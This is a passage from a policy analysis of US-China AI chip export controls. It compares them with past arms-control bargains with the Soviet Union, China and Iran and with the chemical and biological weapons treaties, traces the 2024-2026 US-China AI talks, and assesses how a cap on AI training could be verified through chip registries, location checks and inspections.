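The agreements also did not provide for inspectors, so Washington depended on its intelligence agencies. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, testified that China had delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992, eight months after the first waiver. The Clinton administration did not formally conclude that China had sent complete missiles until November 2000, and it waived the sanctions on the same day. The State Department said it needed a "high standard of evidence", while critics in Congress accused the administration of stalling. A formal finding could have stopped American companies from launching satellites in China, so officials had a commercial reason to delay it.

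China eventually kept its promises better than this record might suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to US government sources, the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in nuclear proliferation or transfers of complete missile systems. Chinese companies still supply parts and materials. In April 2026 the State Department called "entities in China" Iran's main source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missile programme. Vann Van Diepen, a former US official, said that after 20 years Beijing's failure to stop such trade "becomes a choice".

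Bargaining worked better on nuclear exports. In 1996 Washington learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. The magnets were worth about $70,000, but sanctions could have hurt American companies such as Boeing and Westinghouse, which had business in China. The administration settled for China's promise to help only nuclear plants under international inspection. In 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and President Clinton agreed to put into effect a 1985 agreement letting American companies sell reactors to China. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004, although its reactor sales to Pakistan are still disputed.

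Medeiros attributes the difference partly to how far Chinese officials accepted each regime's aim. They came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China, but many did not agree that missiles were dangerous in themselves. The two regimes also treated China differently. The NPT recognises China as a nuclear-armed state, and the NSG admitted it. In *China Issues Missile Export Pledge* (Scoblic 2000), a Chinese embassy spokesman pointed out that suppliers had drawn up the MTCR without China. China has promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines and applied to join in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

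Denial therefore helped in the Chinese case, because Washington could offer to lift restrictions in return for Chinese promises. The gains came slowly, and Beijing treated some of its promises as political favours that depended on good relations. Medeiros found that China became less willing to support arms control because it saw American plans for missile defence as a threat to its security.

This is the closest precedent for trading chips, since it involved the same two governments and a commercial good. But China was promising not to sell weapons to others, which is a much smaller concession than limiting its own weapons. China was also far weaker then and badly wanted American technology and markets, whereas it now turns away many of the Nvidia chips it could have. In the 1990s, private companies stood to lose money if Washington found that China had cheated. Now the government would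 lose money too, because it takes a share of the proceeds from H200 sales.

### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, demanding that it stop enriching uranium and restricting what other countries could sell it. American and European sanctions on oil and banking came on top. Iran kept building, and by 2015 it had more than 19,000 centrifuges. That July it reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* lists its main limits:

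- Iran would keep 6,104 centrifuges, only 5,060 of them running, for ten years.
- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, a level suited to power reactors, for fifteen years.
- It would hold no more than 300 kilograms of that uranium for fifteen years. With further enrichment, this would supply about a quarter of the material for one bomb.
- It would remove the core of its reactor at Arak and redesign the reactor to produce less weapons-grade plutonium.

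Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its centrifuge factories for 20. Inspectors could also ask to visit sites that Iran had not declared. For ten years, a working group of the deal's Joint Commission, on which Iran had a seat, would approve purchases of dual-use goods. This turned part of an embargo into a licensing system that the buyer helped to run. China has not been offered a similar role under any chip export controls.

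In return, the UN ended its sanctions in January 2016, once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required changes. The United States stopped applying its nuclear-related sanctions on oil and banking but kept those concerning missiles, terrorism and human rights. If Iran broke the deal, any of the other parties could restore UN sanctions through a procedure called snapback, which no veto could block.

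Sanctions gave Iran a reason to sign a nuclear agreement, but they had not stopped it from enriching uranium. The governments negotiating with Iran also had to drop their demand that it stop enriching altogether. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, but pressure without that concession had failed for nine years.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later (Al-Monitor, 2025). By September 2025 its stock of enriched uranium was 48 times the permitted size, according to a statement by Britain, France and Germany published by the German Federal Foreign Office. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main nuclear sites that June, and Iran had stopped admitting inspectors to them. The three European governments triggered snapback in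 August, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The procedure worked as written but did not bring Iran back within the limits.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that was supposed to end the fighting and lead to a nuclear agreement within 60 days. Carnegie Endowment (2026) criticised it that month as vague, arguing that in almost 25 years of diplomacy with Iran, precise terms had succeeded even when they were generous. The memorandum collapsed in less than a month. *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026) traces the failure to a clause on the Strait of Hormuz. Iran read the clause as letting it manage shipping and perhaps charge tolls after 60 days, and the United States disagreed.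 The 60-day term ended on 17 August without the planned talks, according to *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (MercoPress, 2026).

In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites and had been unable to verify the uranium stockpile since June 2025. Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports.

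Iran accepted limits that applied to nobody else, which China is unlikely to do. Iran had already promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and China was among the governments pressing it to prove it was complying. China has made no comparable promise about AI, and no similar coalition is asking for one. The more useful lesson is that Iran's compliance did not protect it from renewed sanctions. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to ask what would stop a later American president from going back on a deal with them.

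### The chemical weapons treaty and the biological weapons protocol

The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on chemicals, germs and related equipment. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Its members restrict sales to countries they distrust, and those countries have no vote on the restrictions.

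Developing countries, notably Iran, attacked the Australia Group while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. They relied on what became Article XI of the treaty, under which the parties may not maintain restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemicals and conflict with their treaty obligations. They argued that a country that had given up chemical weapons and opened its factories to inspectors should be able to buy chemicals freely.

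Australia Group members responded in August 1992 by promising to review their controls, aiming to remove them for parties that complied fully with the convention. The convention's text was finished within weeks. China signed it in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, four days before it came into force. But the group did not disband, and Iran and other critics still cite Article XI of the convention against it. India, long a critic of supplier clubs, joined the group in 2018.

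Suppliers and buyers both accepted the limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, had to destroy theirs like every other party. Inspectors watched the destruction, and by July 2023 they had confirmed that all declared stockpiles were gone. They still make routine visits to chemical plants. The convention also made some denial part of the treaty, since parties may not supply the most dangerous listed chemicals to countries outside it. Joining therefore became a way to keep access to trade, and Belfield would like joining an agreement to preserve access to chips in much the same way.

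Existing export controls neither prevented the Chemical Weapons Convention nor did much to produce it. The treaty succeeded partly because most armed forces thought chemical weapons were of limited use, and because governments could agree on what to ban. Few governments think they could do without advanced AI, and they have not agreed on which uses to ban.

The same argument over trade arose over biological weapons, with a worse result. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and from 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol to add one. Developing countries again objected to the Australia Group, this time under Article X, which promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. American officials worried that the protocol would weaken export controls. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, and the negotiations never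 recovered.

Export controls were only one cause of the failure. Daley also lists disputes over commercial secrets and biodefence (research on protection against germ weapons), and draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why the technology made these disputes harder to settle. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Inspectors who could see enough to rule out cheating could also see those processes. The Bush administration would probably have rejected the protocol on those grounds even if nobody had objected to the Australia Group.

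AI shares this problem, because a data centre may serve commercial customers, researchers and the armed forces at once. But a large cluster of chips is easier to find than a fermenter, because it uses a lot of electricity and its chips come from a few factories.

### What the denying side gave up

Wherever denial and agreement coincided, the denying government gave something up. Washington kept its embargo on the Soviet Union but accepted limits on its own missiles. In its bargains with China and Iran, it accepted no limits on itself but gave them business or sanctions relief in return for their promises. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the suppliers destroyed their own weapons and promised to reconsider their export controls. The biological weapons protocol failed when the United States refused to accept its inspections or to put American export controls at risk.

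McGuire's plan follows the Soviet pattern because it would keep the chip controls and offer some restraint on American AI. Proposals to trade chips for limits follow the pattern of the Chinese and Iranian bargains. Washington sold the H200 licences for money, which fits neither pattern.

The means of checking an agreement matter as much as its terms. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, since no instrument could always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides did not agree on a number, but that year they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests without inspectors. Governments that cannot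 verify a broad limit on AI could likewise start with a narrower one, such as a limit on the largest training runs.

But the countries that accepted limits in exchange for access, China in the 1990s and Iran in 2015, were not near-peers of the United States and could not easily get that access elsewhere. The Soviet Union was a near-peer, and what Washington mainly offered it was an equal limit on American weapons. China now falls between these cases. It still needs foreign chipmaking machines, as it once needed customers for its rockets, but its AI companies compete directly with American ones. In exchange for chips or machines, Beijing might make narrow promises, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. Judging by these cases, a cap on China's most advanced AI would probably also require a cap on America's.

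## US-China talks on AI while the controls tightened

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to cap its own AI. Since 2024 they have discussed AI's dangers, agreed in general terms that people should control some military decisions, and promised to set up a line for reporting incidents. The United States repeatedly changed its chip controls over the same period.

| Date | Talks on AI | Chip controls |
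|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to hold talks | Washington tightens the thresholds four weeks earlier |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | No major change |
| November–December 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Washington restricts memory and more chipmaking machines 16 days later |
| 2025 | No official dialogue on AI safety | Washington drops the AI Diffusion Rule, bans and then permits the H20, and approves H200 sales |
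| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | At the end of the month BIS confirms that Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licences |
| September 2026 | A first AI dialogue inside the trade talks, then Xi's state visit to Washington | No major change |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on the 19th | BIS announces the remote-access rule on the 16th, and it takes effect on the 19th |

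### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to McGuire, the American experts set out the risks they thought the two countries most clearly shared, and the Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. McGuire is defending a policy he helped run, but China's foreign ministry also reported that its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides announced no agreement and held no second meeting for 28 months.

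One meeting is weak evidence about China's interest in AI safety. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, so their government was likely to bring up the export controls with the first American officials who came to talk about AI, whatever it thought of the risks.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar declaration in 2022, so China's agreement was the new part. McGuire calls the Lima statement a "sensible and important step" but not a template for harder agreements, because it did not constrain China's development of AI.

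The statement also does not cover AI in early warning, in choosing targets or in advising commanders. It would allow a president to decide within ten minutes how to respond to an attack warning from an AI system, because the president would still make the decision personally.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments were reportedly considering a regular dialogue on AI safety, which McGuire says China had long wanted. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Beijing meeting and a September meeting in Washington led to agreements to improve communication about AI risks. The meetings also produced new trade and investment boards, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

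American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during an eighth round of trade talks in the United States, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had taken place outside that mechanism.

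McGuire had wanted export controls kept out of any AI dialogue, but the officials who discuss AI risks in the trade talks also negotiate tariffs and market access, so either side could easily bring chips into the bargaining. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side, and his department later helped write the remote-access rule. Neither government has announced a deal to exchange chips for restraint on AI.

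Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese side published its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the American passage on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one.

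| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

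The two versions are otherwise so close that they probably come from one negotiated sentence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it. Researchers normally use the term only for systems far more capable than people, and if the channel covered only those systems, there would be no incidents to report yet. Washington evidently means AI in general, so the difference does little harm here, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement that set limits.

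Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither text makes clear whether Washington would have had to report the attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei that month. Earlier agreements with Moscow were much more specific. The hotline memorandum of 1963 had an annex describing the cable route and the equipment. A 1971 agreement obliged each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. These agreements did not impose limits or inspections either, so the AI channel's particular fault is that it does not define an incident.

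A hotline is also of little use if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

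### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

On 10 November Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. This is a reasonable programme for technical talks, but it would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed its tests. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

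Six days after Bessent's speech, BIS announced the remote-access rule. On the same day, China's foreign ministry said the two sides were in touch about the coming summit, according to China News Service. The summit went ahead on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and lasted about an hour.

According to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump proposed cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", the American term, which Xi did not use. The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither account mentions chips, the subject Chinese officials had pressed in Geneva,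 although Beijing denounced the new rule elsewhere.

Bessent gave a more ambitious account the next day. In a CNBC interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

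A commitment to human involvement in any military decision would rule out a drone that picks its own target, while one covering only major operations would allow thousands of such drones once a general had ordered the attack. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". The published Chinese accounts include only Xi's general call for human control, with no reference to military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more than his officials published, or Bessent may have taken a general remark as a specific promise.

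McGuire had predicted in May that the two countries would probably keep AI out of only one military decision, nuclear launch. Bessent's version, if China shares it, goes somewhat beyond that. But McGuire's broader point that neither country will give up the military advantages of AI may still hold, because a requirement for human involvement restricts an army little if a commander can satisfy it by approving the whole operation.

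There seems to have been no announcement by 5 December that the dialogue promised for November took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still discussing in the Chinese outlet Caixin what the next round should cover, and suggested the steps that developers must take before releasing a system. According to a caption to the article, the meeting was due that month. The two governments might count their exchanges in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, but neither appears to have said so.

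### What each commitment leaves out

| Commitment | Published text | What it limits | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | A matching sentence in each government's account | The decision to launch; AI may still warn and advise | No provision |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | One sentence from each side | Nothing | Nothing to check |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | One sentence from each side, with no definition of an incident | Nothing, and no stated duty to notify | No provision |
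| Human involvement in military action (November 2026) | Bessent's remarks; only a general call for human control from China | Autonomy in "major" actions, if Bessent is right | No provision |
| Nuclear-risk dialogue with Russia (November 2026) | A joint declaration with no timetable | Nothing | Nothing to check |

Human control would be hard to verify even under a detailed agreement. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether an officer or a program approved a strike. An inspector who watched the procedure in a command centre would learn little about the software installed there a week later. The commitments therefore depend on each government's interest in keeping them, which is probably strong for nuclear launch and weaker in a fast-moving battle, where the side that waits for human approval may lose.

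Some of this still counts as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broad definition, though it is a long way from the INF Treaty.

### China's view of arms control

The last row of the table comes from another meeting in Shenzhen on the same day, where Vladimir Putin joined Xi and Trump. The three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals, which Trump has wanted since his first term. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the language but added, "We need action on disarmament diplomacy."

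China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in mid-2024, while the United States reported a stockpile of 3,748 in September 2023. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi told the other two presidents that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". China is building more of them, which is compatible with that long-term goal.

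In July 2024 Beijing cited another reason, American arms sales to Taiwan, when it suspended the nuclear consultations it had resumed with Washington the previous November. Four months later Xi agreed to the Lima statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders therefore seem willing to make declarations about nuclear weapons while refusing to discuss limits on them.

McGuire thinks the reluctance has deeper causes than these two. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and he expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way. He also argues that Chinese leaders never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. But in 1969, border fighting with the Soviet Union made them fear a nuclear attack, and they left Beijing for safer places. The scare led to talks, but these were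 about the border. China has also accepted limits and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Applied to AI, China's argument about nuclear arsenals would mean that the United States should accept limits first, because it has far more computing power. A cap on the largest training runs would do much of this without a special clause, since it would restrict American companies before Chinese ones. China's stated objection to nuclear talks is therefore less of an obstacle to such a cap than it looks. American consent might be harder to get, because Trump wants to protect the lead.

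### What the record can show

Chip controls did not prevent talks. Xi agreed to the Geneva meeting four weeks after the US tightened the controls, and he received Trump on the day another tightening took effect. Disputes over Taiwan have disrupted diplomacy more than chip controls have. China cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and in 2024 it suspended the nuclear consultations, again because of Taiwan.

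But some evidence also supports Triolo's view that the controls crowd out substantive discussion. Complaints about them took up part of the Geneva meeting, and the two governments did not hold another dialogue until the Trump administration had approved H200 sales and the trade truce had eased relations. The September agreements followed that loosening, so they fit Triolo's view better than McGuire's. The Shenzhen summit followed a tightening and fits McGuire's view slightly better, if Bessent described it accurately. Yet officials had probably prepared the summit's AI language before BIS announced the rule, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing responds to pressure.

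Other things changed at the same time. ChinaTechNews linked the September agreements to weeks of growing calls from people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation. If both governments came to fear AI more, that alone could have led them to agree, as it does in the bargaining model. American policy on talks also changed when a new president took office.

The years before the controls are a poor comparison. Before October 2022, China could buy the best chips freely and the two governments held no official AI dialogue, but few leaders then thought one urgent. Beijing had also refused to limit its nuclear weapons for decades before the chip controls, which suggests that it might have refused limits on AI without them. The controls could still have made it more reluctant. Evidence that one side proposed a specific, checkable limit and the other rejected it because of chips would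 settle the matter, but the public record contains no such example.

Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Reports before the summit focused on tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires less than four weeks later. A joint sentence on military AI would at least show whether the two presidents agreed to what Bessent described.

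## Whether AI limits could be verified once China makes its own chips

The commitments on AI that the United States and China have made so far include no way to check compliance. A cap on training would need one, because neither government would hold back its laboratories without evidence that the other was doing the same. Inspectors could start with the chips, since training a leading model takes thousands of them. They would count chips as they left the factory, record where each one went, monitor what it computed, and visit when the records did not match. Most of this is easier when a few foreign companies supply everyone's chips, but China increasingly makes its own.

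### Counting, locating, recording and inspecting

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how Washington and Beijing could check on each other. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. It also helps that few factories make advanced chips. Fewer than two dozen made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working.

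A registry would give each chip an identity number at the factory and track it until it was destroyed. This needs engineering but no new science. Governments would also have to find the chips already sold, using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. It is unclear whether agencies could find a site with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 may be very hard to find.

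Inspectors could visit declared data centres today, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stayed there. Remote checks rely on timing. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 kilometres away. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*), and a network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could sign replies from another machine, so a chip in Shenzhen would seem to be in Singapore.

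Recording what chips do is the hardest step. Under "compute accounting", a data centre logs all its jobs, and the verifier re-runs parts of some of them to check the log. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. Both governments would have to trust the data centre that does the re-running, and Scher and Thiergart list such centres among the things that need early work. Software can also recognise training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody was trying to fool it. A developer could also split a run into smaller jobs. In theory, the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22.

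A cruder method is to restrict the cables between groups of chips. Inspectors could let the chips in each group of 128 communicate freely but limit the data going in or out, allowing enough to answer users' questions in text but too little to train a large model across many groups. Scher and Thiergart like this approach because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. It may not work for long, though, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

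The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would seal an AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. The second processor could count operations, block unlicensed work and wipe its secrets if anyone opened the case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and four more years before enough data centres have them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

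| Step | Possible now | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Customs data, sales records, monitoring of known factories | A registry that follows every chip |
| Locate | Visits to declared sites, with cameras between visits | Remote checks with keys that a government could not extract |
| Record | Billing records, power use, and software that recognises training if the operator cooperates | On-chip meters and proofs of training that a government could not fake |
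| Inspect | Visits, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers | No technical obstacle, but the host must consent |

Inspections can make up for some of the missing technology, which is why Scher and Thiergart think verification is feasible with enough political will. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties the right to demand inspections at short notice, though none has used it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also cites the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme as a model. It has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

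People may reveal research that chip counts would miss. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known technique could find every cluster of that size. A cap on training would therefore leave researchers free to find better methods, which have been cutting the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third of the previous year's level.

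### A draft treaty with denial in it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could review the code and data. Further training of existing models would have to stay below 10^23 operations.

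To support these limits, the chip rules would require each party to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days, hand over a register of them in the same period, and update it at least every 90 days. Each party would also give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

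Article VI of the draft would have parties sell AI chips to one another under a presumption of approval, and to everyone else under a "presumption of denial", the phrase that BIS used for most chip sales to China. Unlike the BIS rules, the draft would hold suppliers to the same cap as their customers and let any state that joined buy chips. Its treatment of non-parties resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule against selling the most dangerous chemicals to states outside the treaty. Denial can thus be part of an arms control agreement, where it gives other states a reason to join.

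Chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules, because a party could build up factories and then withdraw. Each sale, even between parties, would need the consent of an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The United States could keep blocking sales of the best lithography machines to Chinese factories, but China could also veto the sale of a Dutch machine to an American factory, which no export control lets it do now.

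The MIRI researchers concede that neither government had the political will for such an agreement in 2025, and that the United States would give up its lead. The cap is also very low. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, and the draft would also ban some AI research. A government that only wanted to slow the race would probably start with a higher limit, and the trade clause would work just as well with that limit.

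### How export controls help and hinder the count

Controls on chipmaking machines help verification by keeping advanced production in few places. Scher and Thiergart add that when fewer countries hold large numbers of chips, a verification system needs the cooperation of fewer governments. They also say an agreement might be unnecessary for a time if strict controls and very good security kept frontier AI inside the United States, because Washington could then regulate it alone.

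Export controls have also given companies a reason to build tracking tools. By December 2025 Nvidia had built location software and demonstrated it privately but had not released it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The software was to be an optional update for customers. On 30 November 2026, days after the remote-access rule took effect, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small fraction of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects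 Nvidia to make this year.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Companies might track the chips through inspections, signed statements or signals from the chips. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm the account.

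*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package. One of the other bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the third would tighten the limits on chipmaking machines and their servicing. The package would therefore make American chips easier to count, but it would also give China more reason to stop relying on them.

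Chips made in China are harder for outsiders to count than chips made abroad. Researchers' estimates of Huawei's output this year differ widely, and no American law can require Huawei to install a location check. But the chips pass through few factories, mainly those of SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Inspectors could count them at the gates, much as American inspectors once monitored the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The inspectors would need Beijing's permission, whereas Washington can learn what TSMC ships without it.

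Export controls have also made some American chips harder to count, because smugglers hide sales that legal sellers would record. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China is larger than all the computing power it expects Huawei to produce this year.

On-chip controls might also come too late. If they take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machines until after 2030, but they could arrive before the controls are in wide use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the controls could be ready only after foreign chipmakers had lost their leverage. It also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development and very loose ones let evasion continue.

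### What a margin of error could hide

Suppose that China has made 880,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch's estimate for Huawei this year, and declares slightly fewer. Suppose also that each undeclared chip runs for a year at half its top speed of 1,979 teraflops, that they can all work on the same training run, and that nothing else reveals them. Each chip then performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations in that year (1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds). Dividing a cap by that figure gives the number of undeclared chips needed to reach it.

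| Cap on a training run | Hidden chips that reach it in a year | Share of 880,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (the MIRI draft) | 32 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 | 3,200 | 0.4% |
| 10^27 | 32,000 | 3.6% |
| 10^28 | 320,000 | 36% |

Inspectors could not count chips to within 32, so the MIRI draft could not rely on the count alone. It limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s to make cheating slow, because a cluster that size would take two years to reach the cap. With a cap of 10^27 operations, the count could be off by more than 3%, a level of accuracy that seems achievable for inspectors inside the factories.

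Without access to the factories, verifiers would have to rely on estimates like those that researchers publish now. The Institute for Progress put Huawei's 2026 output at no more than 550,000 H100-equivalents. If China declared that number but had made the 880,000 that Epoch estimated, the undeclared 330,000 could perform about 10^28 operations in a year, a hundred times the level at which Belfield would have governments look closely at a training run.

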